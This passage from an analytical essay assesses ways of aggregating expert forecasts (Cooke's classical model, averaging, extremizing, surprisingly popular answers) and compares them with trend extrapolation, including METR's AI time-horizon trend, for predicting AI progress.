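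Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested how well the method predicts answers to questions that weren't used to set the weights. The real questions in these studies rarely get answers, so Clemen used the seed questions, whose answers are known, removing one at a time, recalculating the weights from the rest, and predicting the missing answer. Cooke's weighting beat equal weighting in nine of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, it would do at least that well about one time in five.

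Cooke replied that removing one question biases the test against weighting. In his example, one expert gives a coin an 80 percent chance of heads and another gives it 20 percent. After five heads and five tails, they have done equally well and get equal weight, so the combined forecast is 50 percent. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert seems to have done better and gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast becomes 68 percent heads, and the analyst then tests it on the removed tail. If the analyst removes a head instead, the combined forecast gives that head only a 32 percent chance.

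Later tests removed larger groups of questions. Cooke used each half of a study's seed questions to predict the other half. In 2014, Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) set the weights with 80 percent of the questions and tested them on the rest. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended this test to more studies.

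| Test | Comparisons | Won by weighting |
|---|---|---|
| One question removed at a time (2008) | 14 studies | 9 |
| Half predicting the other half (2008) | 26, from 13 studies | 20 |
| Every possible split (2014) | 62 studies | 45 |
| 80 percent predicting 20 percent (2017) | 33 studies | 26 |
| The same test, extended (2020) | 49 studies | 42 |

The rows overlap because the last includes the 33 studies above it, but luck is very unlikely to explain 42 wins out of 49. Weighting can still fail badly in a particular study. In the 2017 test, the weighted forecast's score ranged from less than half to more than seven times the equal-weight score.

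Weighting did better in these tests because it gave narrower ranges, even though its calibration was slightly worse. On new questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with weighting and 0.54 without. That tradeoff may be good in engineering, but it is less attractive for AI, because forecasters' ranges have sometimes been much too narrow already, as they were for the MATH benchmark in 2022.

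Weighting also brings the central forecast closer to the truth, though by less than reported. Cooke and colleagues report a "65% reduction in prediction error" compared with simply averaging the experts' medians. They actually calculated that the average's error was typically 1.65 times as large, which means weighting reduced the error by about 39 percent. Averaging the experts' full distributions with equal weights had already reduced it by about 32 percent, so the weights themselves removed only about 12 percent of the remaining error, apparently on the same questions used to set them. Eggstaff and colleagues tested new questions and found the weighted median closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74 percent of 75 million predictions. They produced those millions of predictions by reusing the same few hundred answers in different splits, so the number is less impressive than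 it sounds.

A shuffling test gives better evidence that experts really differ. Cooke and colleagues randomly swapped answers among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study, to see how much scores would vary if only chance separated the experts. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95 percent of the shuffled panels. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies. Cooke and colleagues estimate that in about a fifth of the studies, there may be no real differences between experts for weighting to use.

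With few seed questions, real differences in calibration are hard to detect. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) considers an expert whose 90 percent ranges contain the truth only 60 percent of the time. This expert has a 24 percent chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated one on five seed questions, and a 14 percent chance on ten. The weights can also depend heavily on a single question. In a study with 23 seed questions, removing one could lower the leading expert's weight from 77 percent to 41 percent or raise it to 100 percent, depending on the question.

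Clemen also asked whether the method encourages experts to answer each question honestly. Cooke's scores reward honesty only over a whole set of answers, in the long run. Cooke defends this with two imaginary weather forecasters who use the same ten probabilities equally often. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it always rains when the stated chance is above 50 percent and never when it is below. Their Brier scores are 0.17 and 0.08, and lower is better, so the badly calibrated forecaster gets the better score. Cooke takes this as a reason not to use such scores for weighting. Someone planning a picnic would still choose the second forecaster, and so might someone who wants to know which AI milestones will come first.

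Researchers still disagree about whether weighting is worthwhile, as Hanea, McBride and colleagues describe in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites evidence that equal weights do about as well as performance weights or only slightly worse. But Colson and Cooke read one of the papers it cites, by Flandoli and colleagues, as generally favoring the classical model on calibration. Most of the favorable tests come from Cooke and his co-authors, although the data are public and anyone can repeat the tests.

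### When every expert is too slow

Weighting experts cannot move the group's forecast outside the range of their individual forecasts. If every expert's median date for a milestone is later than 2030, each gives it less than a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030. Any weighted average of those chances is also below 50 percent, so the group's median date is later than 2030 too. The same is true of every other percentile, so if every expert gives an early arrival less than a 5 percent chance, the weighted average is also below 5 percent.

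If all the experts predict progress too late, weighting can at best favor those whose predictions are least late. This can still improve the forecast a lot when experts disagree as much as LEAP's panel did about FrontierMath. Giving all the weight to roughly the most optimistic quarter of that panel would have raised the forecast for 2030 from 75 percent to at least 90, but AI passed 90 percent in 2026.

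Weighting also helps less when nobody is well calibrated. Colson and Cooke compared the weighted forecast's score on new questions with the equal-weight score. The weighted score was typically 1.54 times as high in studies where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, but only 1.14 times as high where it was below 0.05. A bias that all AI forecasters share would put a panel of them in the second group.

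### Finding seed questions for AI

Colson and Cooke point out that picking superforecasters is a form of performance weighting that gives zero weight to 98 percent of the people tested. The tests were mostly about world affairs, and in the 2022 tournament the people who had passed them did worse on AI questions than domain experts did. This result is weak evidence for Cooke's rule that seed questions should come from the experts' own field.

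Past benchmark scores are the obvious source of seed questions for AI. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* similarly tested experts on past price changes before asking them to predict future ones. But few people remember the price of butter in a particular month, while many AI researchers remember that Minerva scored about 50 percent on MATH in 2022. They could give a narrow range around the right answer and earn a large weight just for remembering it. Obscure benchmarks would reduce this problem but might mainly reward people who read a lot of papers.

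*World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the ideal seed question as one whose true value is unknown when the experts answer but becomes known later. For AI, experts could forecast benchmark scores or company revenue a few months ahead. LEAP already collects such forecasts. It asks for 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, but the calibration formula still works if the expected share in each bin is set to 0.25. With these percentiles, though, a result just above the 75th counts the same as one far above it.

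Conditions may also change between the test and the forecast. Weights based on the AI Digest survey for 2025 might have slightly favored the more cautious forecasters, just before progress sped up in 2026. Long-range forecasts are harder to weight, since accuracy on short-range questions in the 2022 tournament was almost uncorrelated with long-range views. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against.

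Even good seed questions about AI would probably not be independent, because one better model can raise scores on several benchmarks at once. A surprise that moves many answers in the same direction can give even perfectly calibrated experts very poor scores. In simulations in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026), a test that should have rejected 5 percent of calibrated experts rejected up to 68 percent. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve this. In Calleo's model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them contains no more information than about 15 independent questions.

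The simplest correction is to count fewer questions. If the ten benchmarks in the earlier example carry only as much information as five independent ones, the slow expert's statistic falls from 14.7 to 7.3 and the calibration score rises from 0.002 to 0.06. The better expert's score rises from 0.68 to 0.86. Without a cut-off, the slow expert's share of the weight would rise from under 1 percent to about 15 percent. The weights depend on how closely the benchmarks are related, which the analyst has to estimate from very little data.

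So far, researchers have applied these methods more to AI's risks than to its capabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries estimated how severe various harms would be over five years. The studies using IDEA were about cyberattacks, and Murray and colleagues averaged their experts' answers without weighting them by calibration. No published study appears to have used IDEA or the classical model to forecast when AI will reach particular milestones. Once enough of LEAP's questions have resolved, its researchers could run the first such test on existing data by weighting experts according to their results on earlier questions and checking whether the weights improve the forecasts for later ones.

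## Averaging, medians and extremizing

Most published AI forecasts combine opinions more simply than Cooke's method does, by taking the mean or median of everyone's answers and weighting each person equally. This relies on individual mistakes cancelling out, so it works less well when forecasters share more of their error.

### What averaging cancels

Suppose $n$ people forecast a benchmark score that will turn out to be $y$. Person $i$ answers

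$$x_i = y + b + e_i$$

where $b$ is a bias common to the whole group and $e_i$ is a further error that averages zero over many questions, with standard deviation $s$. Any two people's further errors have a correlation $r$, because forecasters read the same papers and the same new models surprise them.

The group average is then wrong by $b$ plus the average of the $e_i$. That second part has a variance of $\frac{1}{n^2}\left(ns^2 + n(n-1)rs^2\right)$, since each of the $n$ people contributes $s^2$ and each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs contributes $rs^2$. Adding the squared bias gives the expected squared error:

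$$E\big[(\bar x - y)^2\big] = b^2 + s^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)r\right)$$

Adding forecasters shrinks only the $1/n$ terms. The table below assumes a bias of −20 points, $s = 15$ and $r = 0.3$. The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error.

| Number of forecasters | Typical error (points) | Typical error if there were no bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 15.0 |
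| 5 | 22.3 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 22.0 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 21.7 | 8.3 |
| No limit | 21.6 | 8.2 |

Averaging the forecasts of a hundred people cuts the error by about an eighth, and most of that reduction comes from the first five people. Without the bias, averaging would cut the error nearly in half.

The amount of disagreement within the group doesn't show how biased its forecasts are. In this example the forecasts would scatter around their own average by about 12.5 points, or $s\sqrt{1-r}$, whether the bias was 20 points or zero. Even knowing the result of a single question, we can't tell bias from a surprise that caught all the forecasters, such as Minerva's MATH score.

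In the 2022 tournament, taking the group median improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If participants' scores followed a bell curve, the median forecast did about as well as a participant at the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the pooled forecasts beat a rule that predicted no change, but they did not beat one that continued the existing trend.

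This result is unsurprising given the formula. Individual errors were large, so pooling could cancel a lot of error, but it left the errors that participants shared. A trend rule has errors of its own, but it isn't affected by a group's shared belief that, say, progress is about to slow. However, the comparison covers all the resolved questions, not just those on AI, so we can infer little from it about how large the shared error on AI was.

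### Bias, information and noise

Ville Satopää, Marat Salikhov, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers (2021) tried to measure these kinds of error separately in *Bias, Information, Noise*, using forecasts from geopolitical tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Their BIN model assumes each forecaster sees an imperfect signal of whether an event will happen. Bias is how far the signal is too high or too low on average, information is how closely it follows the outcome, and noise is variation unrelated to the outcome.

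The tournaments improved accuracy by training people in probability, putting them in teams, and picking out the best as superforecasters. Satopää and colleagues attributed roughly half of the improvement to less noise, and roughly a quarter each to less bias and more information. Even the training, which was meant to reduce bias, worked mainly by reducing noise.

In 2023 the same four researchers applied the model to ways of combining forecasts, in *Decomposing the effects of crowd-wisdom aggregators*. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more elaborate statistical methods also reduced bias and made better use of the forecasters' information. The forecasts were about elections, treaties and wars, so the shares of improvement due to noise, bias and information may differ for AI, but the result for simple averaging is what the formula predicts.

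### Mean, median and log-odds

Suppose five people give a milestone chances of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 60 percent. The mean is 19.2 percent and the median is 10. A third method converts each probability to log-odds, averages those, and converts back:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar\ell}}, \qquad \bar\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

This is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Here it gives 10.5 percent.

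The log-odds method is more sensitive to extreme answers than the mean or the median. If the most doubtful person says 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the mean falls only to 19.0 and the median doesn't change, while the log-odds result falls to 6.9. Adamczewski considers this sensitivity appealing in theory, since a factor of ten is a real difference of opinion, but only if people mean the tiny probabilities they give. Survey respondents who enter 0.1 percent may just mean "no".

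When a group underestimates progress, the mean has an advantage because a few optimists can raise it. If the milestone in the first example arrives, the Brier penalty is 0.65 for the mean, 0.80 for log-odds and 0.81 for the median. If it doesn't arrive, the mean does worst, but its penalty is only 0.04, compared with 0.01 for the other two.

### How pooling changes the survey dates

Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis of the AI Impacts survey tested whether such choices affect the dates that people quote.

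The survey team had fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski substituted curves that pass through all three points, tried several other families as well, and found that the group's dates barely changed. Most of the original fits had been acceptable, although a gamma curve can usually pass through only two of the three points. In the worst cases, the fitting procedure matched two points and ignored the third. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance of a milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98 percent, a 777-fold difference in the odds.

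The choice between mean and median changed the results far more.

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, every task | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Mean, every occupation | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Median, both questions combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The occupation date is 2110 here and 2116 in the survey's own paper.) The last row differs from the others partly because it merges the two questions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of pooling. But Adamczewski also compared the two rules on single questions, and each time the median gave lower probabilities than the mean for early years and higher ones for late years.

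The year 2843 is so late because some respondents think full automation may never happen. Their low probabilities keep the mean below 80 percent for centuries, whereas the median reaches 80 percent once most respondents are at least that confident.

The early years matter more when forecasts are too late. Among respondents asked in 2023 for the chance that machines could do every task within ten years, the mean was 18 percent and the median 10 percent. For the chance that machines could do every occupation, the mean was 6 percent and the median zero. A forecast that uses this median of zero rules out something that part of the panel considers quite possible. If that outcome occurs, the forecast gets the worst possible Brier score.

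Adamczewski still chose the median, with "very low" confidence that it was an improvement, because it gives the same answer whether the analyst pools years or probabilities. Adamczewski could not pool the log-odds of the raw answers because many respondents had answered exactly 0 or 100 percent, and a single such answer determines the result. When Adamczewski raised answers below 10 percent to 10 and lowered those above 90 to 90, pooling log-odds gave roughly the same curve as the ordinary mean. So the published method in effect treats a 1-in-1,000 chance much like a 1-in-10 chance.

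### Why pooled probabilities are often too timid

Extremizing is an adjustment that an analyst makes after pooling. It multiplies the log-odds of the pooled probability by a factor $a$ greater than 1, which pushes the probability away from 50 percent:

$$p' = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

With $a = 2$, a forecast of 70 percent becomes 84 percent, and 30 percent becomes 16.

Jonathan Baron, Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) gave the rationale for extremizing in *Two reasons to make aggregated probability forecasts more extreme*. One reason is that probabilities stop at 0 and 100 percent. If the right answer is 95 percent, a careless forecaster can be at most 5 points too high but can easily be 30 points too low, so random mistakes pull the mean, but not the median, toward the middle.

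The other reason applies to the median as well. People who know they have seen only part of the evidence sensibly make cautious forecasts. Suppose two analysts both start at 50 percent, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that doubles the odds. Each forecasts 67 percent, so their average is also 67 percent. But someone who had seen both pieces would have odds of four to one, or 80 percent, which is what doubling the log-odds gives. If the analysts had read the same report, 67 percent would be right and extremizing would make the combined forecast overconfident.

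Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested the idea in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, with forecasts of 69 geopolitical events from more than 1,300 people. They averaged the log-odds and multiplied the average by a factor estimated from the data. This method was more accurate than several standard ways of pooling forecasts.

Later work found that the best factor depends on the group. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that forecasts from teams of superforecasters often needed very little or no extremizing, presumably because the team members had already shared what they knew. Forecasts from people who rated their own expertise highly also needed less.

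Organizers of the same tournaments randomly assigned some forecasters to state probabilities and others to trade in prediction markets. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that the best polls, pooled with the best methods, were often at least as accurate as the markets. Those methods also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, so we can't attribute all of their accuracy to extremizing.

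Market prices can also be underconfident, meaning too close to 50 percent. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analyzed 292 million trades on 327,000 yes-or-no contracts from the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket and found that this was the dominant error. Its size varied with the subject and with how far away the event was, so a single correction for all questions is hard to defend.

### Extremizing a forecast that leans the wrong way

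The domain experts in the 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 24.6 percent to four AI results that later happened. Extremizing this average by doubling its log-odds lowers it to 9.6 percent. Extremizing the four probabilities separately before averaging gives about 14 percent. Both methods make the forecast worse, and the first would lower the superforecasters' 9.7 percent to about 1 percent.

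This is consistent with the geopolitical results. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves that a small push away from 50 percent is more likely to improve a pooled forecast than to harm it, but the proof assumes each forecaster is calibrated on their own evidence. Forecasters who all expect too little progress violate that assumption. AI forecasters also rely on much of the same public evidence, such as benchmark records and company announcements, so they have less separate knowledge to combine.

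The choice of 50 percent as the neutral point is also questionable. The two analysts in the example both started there before they saw any evidence. If forecasters start from a lower figure, the same logic supports pushing away from that figure instead. Suppose people with no special knowledge of AI would have given the tournament's outcomes a 10 percent chance. In that case, the experts' evidence raised the odds to reach 24.6 percent, and doubling the shift in log-odds gives about 49 percent.

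*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) extends this idea to quantities by moving the average further from the value people would expect without their particular evidence. In 2021 the best MATH score was 6.9 percent, and the Hypermind forecast for 2022 was 12.7 percent. Using the 2021 record as that value and doubling the predicted gain raises the forecast to 18.5 percent, which is closer to the actual 50.3 percent but still far below it.

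Extremizing can make the same kind of forecast better or worse, depending on a baseline that nobody observes. An analyst who picks the baseline after seeing the results can make the method look good on almost any data. A fair test would fix the baseline and the extremizing factor in advance, for example by asking people outside the field before asking the experts.

### When a minority knows better

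Averaging and extremizing both follow the majority. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Dražen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, 2017) proposed a way to find cases where the majority is wrong. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. The method then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted.

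Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is large and famous, and they expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted, and the method picks it. Across questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made about 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote.

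A panel on AI could work the same way. Suppose 30 of 100 panelists expect a milestone by a given date because they have heard of an unpublished result. They know few others have heard of it, so they predict that 20 percent of the panel will say yes. The other 70 predict 5 percent. The method picks yes because the actual share, 30 percent, is higher than the average prediction of 9.5 percent.

But if the 30 are merely enthusiasts, they may assume that most people agree with them. If they predict that 60 percent will say yes and the others predict 30 percent, the average prediction is 39 percent. Only 30 percent actually say yes, so the method picks no.

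AI forecasting does have informed minorities of this kind. For example, one Hypermind participant knew GPT-4's MMLU score early. The method is less promising for a five-year forecast, where the optimists may have no private facts and simply trust a trend that everyone can see more than others do.

There is modest evidence that the method works on real predictions. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowd predictions?*, Rutchick and colleagues (2020) tried it on American football games, basketball games and the 2018 US midterm elections. The method did slightly better than other ways of pooling predictions when they applied it to people who had shown expertise on a test. It chooses between given answers rather than producing a date or a probability, so anyone using it to forecast AI would have to ask the panel about one deadline at a time. The 2022 tournament would be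 a suitable place to try it, because its participants also predicted one another's forecasts.

### A million forecasts

Forecasting sites are well calibrated overall, so pooling does not leave large biases everywhere. In a study published in *PNAS* in October 2026, a team led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University analyzed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The forecasts covered 12 subject areas, a decade of events, and horizons from hours to years. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok 2026) quotes the study's main finding that the stated probabilities were "highly calibrated" overall.

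According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), forecasts were also well calibrated only a quarter of the way through a contract's life. They became more accurate as the event approached, mainly because people got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

The team did find that the platforms overestimated the chance of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated it for events involving elections. The technology bias is the opposite of the error on AI benchmarks, but it matches Dillon's finding that the Metaculus crowd expected too many AI developments on yes-or-no questions.

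Technology is a broad category, and many of its contracts are probably about whether a company will launch a product by a certain date. People can overestimate how many products will launch while underestimating what those products will be able to do. NEWSru.co.il gives no separate figure for AI, and the overall result can't be used as one. If AI benchmark questions made up 1 percent of the million and their probabilities were 20 points too low on average, they would shift the overall average by only 0.2 points.

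## Trend extrapolation compared with expert judgment

Combining expert forecasts cannot remove an error that all the experts share. Extrapolating from past measurements avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what anyone expects, though it has other problems. The longest records for testing this method come from energy technology, where researchers have compared extrapolations directly with expert forecasts.

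### Cost curves and energy experts

Two simple rules describe how technologies get cheaper. Moore's law, in its general form, has the cost fall by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, the cost falls by the same percentage each time total production doubles:

$$C = C_0\left(\frac{X}{X_0}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $C$ is the cost after $X$ units, $C_0$ is the cost after $X_0$ units, and $b$ sets how fast the cost falls as production grows. If $b$ is 0.32, each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20 percent. When production grows at a steady rate $g$, so that $X/X_0 = e^{gt}$, the cost is $C_0e^{-bgt}$ and the two laws give the same forecast.

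Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on 62 technologies. They used the data up to some past year to forecast the years that followed, then compared the forecasts with what happened. Wright's law was the most accurate, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) checked cost forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years later. The forecasts came from experts questioned in earlier studies and from four models based on Wright's or Moore's law. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' medians were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate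 the pace of technological change*.

But for five of the six technologies, the models and the experts both forecast costs that were too high. The models underestimated progress by less than the experts did. Meng and colleagues suspect that widespread policies and market changes lowered costs across the whole energy sector. If so, the six results are closer to one large surprise than to six independent tests.

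*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) used cost-forecasting methods tested on past data from more than 50 technologies. The paper notes that most energy models had overestimated the cost of renewable energy and underestimated how fast it would spread. Testing a method on past data also shows how large its errors tend to be, so an analyst can use those errors to set a range around each forecast.

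That range depends on the length of the record. Suppose the logarithm of a cost changes by a fixed average amount each year, plus a random shock with standard deviation $k$. If an analyst estimates the average from $m$ years of data and forecasts $\tau$ years ahead, the variance of the error is

$$k^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated slope. The typical error of a five-year forecast is $2.4k$ with 30 years of data and $3.7k$ with three. AI records are usually short because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. The formula also assumes that the underlying rate never changes.

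### Wind power got cheaper faster than either method predicted

*Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) reported a 2015 survey of 163 experts. Berkeley Lab, which ran the survey, summarized their median forecasts as a 24 to 30 percent fall in cost by 2030. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) found that the cost of onshore wind power had already fallen by 28 to 36 percent between 2014 and 2019. The 2019 cost was lower than even the median expert's low estimate, the level that costs were given only a 10 percent chance of falling below.

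For onshore wind, extrapolating the historical trend would have been about as wrong as the experts were. Between 2014 and 2019, costs fell 35 to 46 percent with each doubling of capacity, two to four times the historical rate. For offshore wind, the experts did clearly better than extrapolation. Some studies showed offshore costs rising from 2000 to 2014, so extrapolation would probably have predicted further increases. The experts correctly expected a fall, though a much smaller one than the 28 to 49 percent that followed.

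Cheap loans and steel explain only a little of the error. Competitive auctions may have put more pressure on prices than the experts expected. The experts had expected larger turbines to be the most important source of savings, but turbines grew faster than they had forecast, completing nearly half of the growth expected over 16 years in just five.

Wiser and colleagues found that the more accurate experts gave lower cost estimates and wider ranges. The wide ranges are a good sign, but the low estimates may not be, because optimists will score well whenever costs fall faster than nearly everyone predicts.

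### Two simple rules in the 2022 tournament

In the 2022 tournament, individual participants beat neither the trend rule nor a rule that predicted no change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

Questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities favor both the no-change rule and trend extrapolation. Suppose 20 independent events each have a 5 percent chance of happening, and the no-change rule gives each a zero chance. There is a 36 percent chance that none of them happens, in which case the rule gets a perfect Brier score and a forecaster who correctly said 5 percent every time gets a slightly worse one. With a slow-moving quantity, last year's value is nearly right and the trend is usually closer still, so a person who adjusts either one is likely to add more error than they remove.

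The institute's summary gives no separate score for the rules on AI questions, but the MATH benchmark shows how they could have performed. After Minerva's result in June 2022, a no-change rule would have predicted 50 percent, but the record at the end of 2024 was 94.8 percent. The trend rule's forecast depends on when the analyst applied it. Just before Minerva, the record was about 7 percent and the trend was almost flat. After Minerva, the record had risen by 43 points in 16 months, and a straight line through the two scores passes 100 percent, the maximum score, in early 2024.

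Extrapolating the same two scores on the log-odds scale gives 88 percent for June 2023, 18 points above the actual record of 69.6. It gives 99 percent for the end of 2024, which is a better forecast than the domain experts' median of 80 percent. Few analysts would trust a line drawn through two points, but almost no other scores were available.

### Reading a forecast from METR's trend

METR's time horizon gives a longer record, because it covers tasks of very different difficulty. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, from picking out the right file in a few seconds to programming projects that take many hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, had each AI model try every task about eight times, and fitted a curve to each model's results:

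$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, $h$, is the value of $t$ at which the chance is 50 percent. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them.

Kwa and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons against the models' release dates. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

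A forecast of when AI will manage a month-long task can start from the latest horizon, o3's 110 minutes. A working month is 167 hours, which is 91 times as long, so reaching it takes about 6.5 doublings ($2^{6.5} \approx 91$). At 207 days per doubling, that is 1,350 days, which leads from April 2025 to December 2028. Kwa and colleagues' extrapolation gave a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031. Theirs runs later presumably in part because o3 was above the fitted line, so a forecast from the line starts with a shorter horizon.

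In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks. The doubling time was still 196 days since 2019, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The best model measured, Claude Opus 4.5 from late November 2025, had a revised horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. Extrapolating from that model at these three rates gives very different forecasts.

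| Trend measured since | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 | One-month horizon reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 22 hours | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 45 hours | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 122 hours | February 2027 |

All three rows use the same starting point and method, so their differences come almost entirely from which years the analyst counts. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes Cotra's forecast of 24 hours by December, with an upper estimate of 40 hours. The 24-hour forecast was close to the first row. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was then measured at about 12 hours, while even the fastest row gives less than ten hours by that date.

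### Has the rate changed?

Some of the apparent acceleration came from changing the test. METR's new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. METR thinks the new tasks are better but acknowledges that they may measure a slightly different trend.

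The slope is otherwise fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the calculation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could change if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

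Epoch AI's data also point to faster progress. Epoch combines scores from many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, and Todd cites its finding that the top score on the index has risen nearly twice as fast since 2024 as it did before. This supports METR's result, but it is not independent evidence, because many of the same models appear in both records.

Forecasters who expect a trend to speed up can also be wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, well short of eight hours, although progress was perhaps 50 percent faster than the historical rate. A forecaster who continued the recent trend would have done better than one who acted on those arguments, but would have been too slow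 half a year later.

### Above 16 hours

The trend is now hard to follow because the test has too few tasks that current models fail. METR needs plenty of these to find the task length at which a model fails half the time. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the confidence interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI reported that METR's own staff warned people not to rely on the exact figure. People had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more.

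METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's line to tasks a year long, follows METR's rule of leaving models with horizons above 16 hours out of the fit. This keeps out bad data, but it also excludes the models with the highest scores, so the line would not show an acceleration beyond 16 hours. By October 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit since 2023 gave a doubling time of 129 days, almost the same as in January. That stability is weak evidence that the trend has held, because several newer models had no measured horizon.

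In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse when a task required judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

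Equal steps on METR's chart may not represent equal increases in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that the time humans need for a task predicts fairly well how hard it is for AI, but that the relationship bends for tasks of about two to 30 minutes. A doubling in that range may therefore represent more or less progress than a doubling elsewhere.

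The largest doubt is whether the trend applies to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

Different ways of timing people could explain part of this gap. METR mostly times people who are new to a project, and Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took five to 18 times longer to fix problems than the people who maintained the code. If the companies timed their own staff, their horizons would be much shorter. But a constant difference would not change the doubling time, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations. Four months at one company is a short record,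 and the extrapolated figures come from Epoch AI's index rather than from direct tests. Still, a forecaster who uses METR's line to predict changes in real software work should expect it to predict them too early.

### Scoring the AI Futures Project

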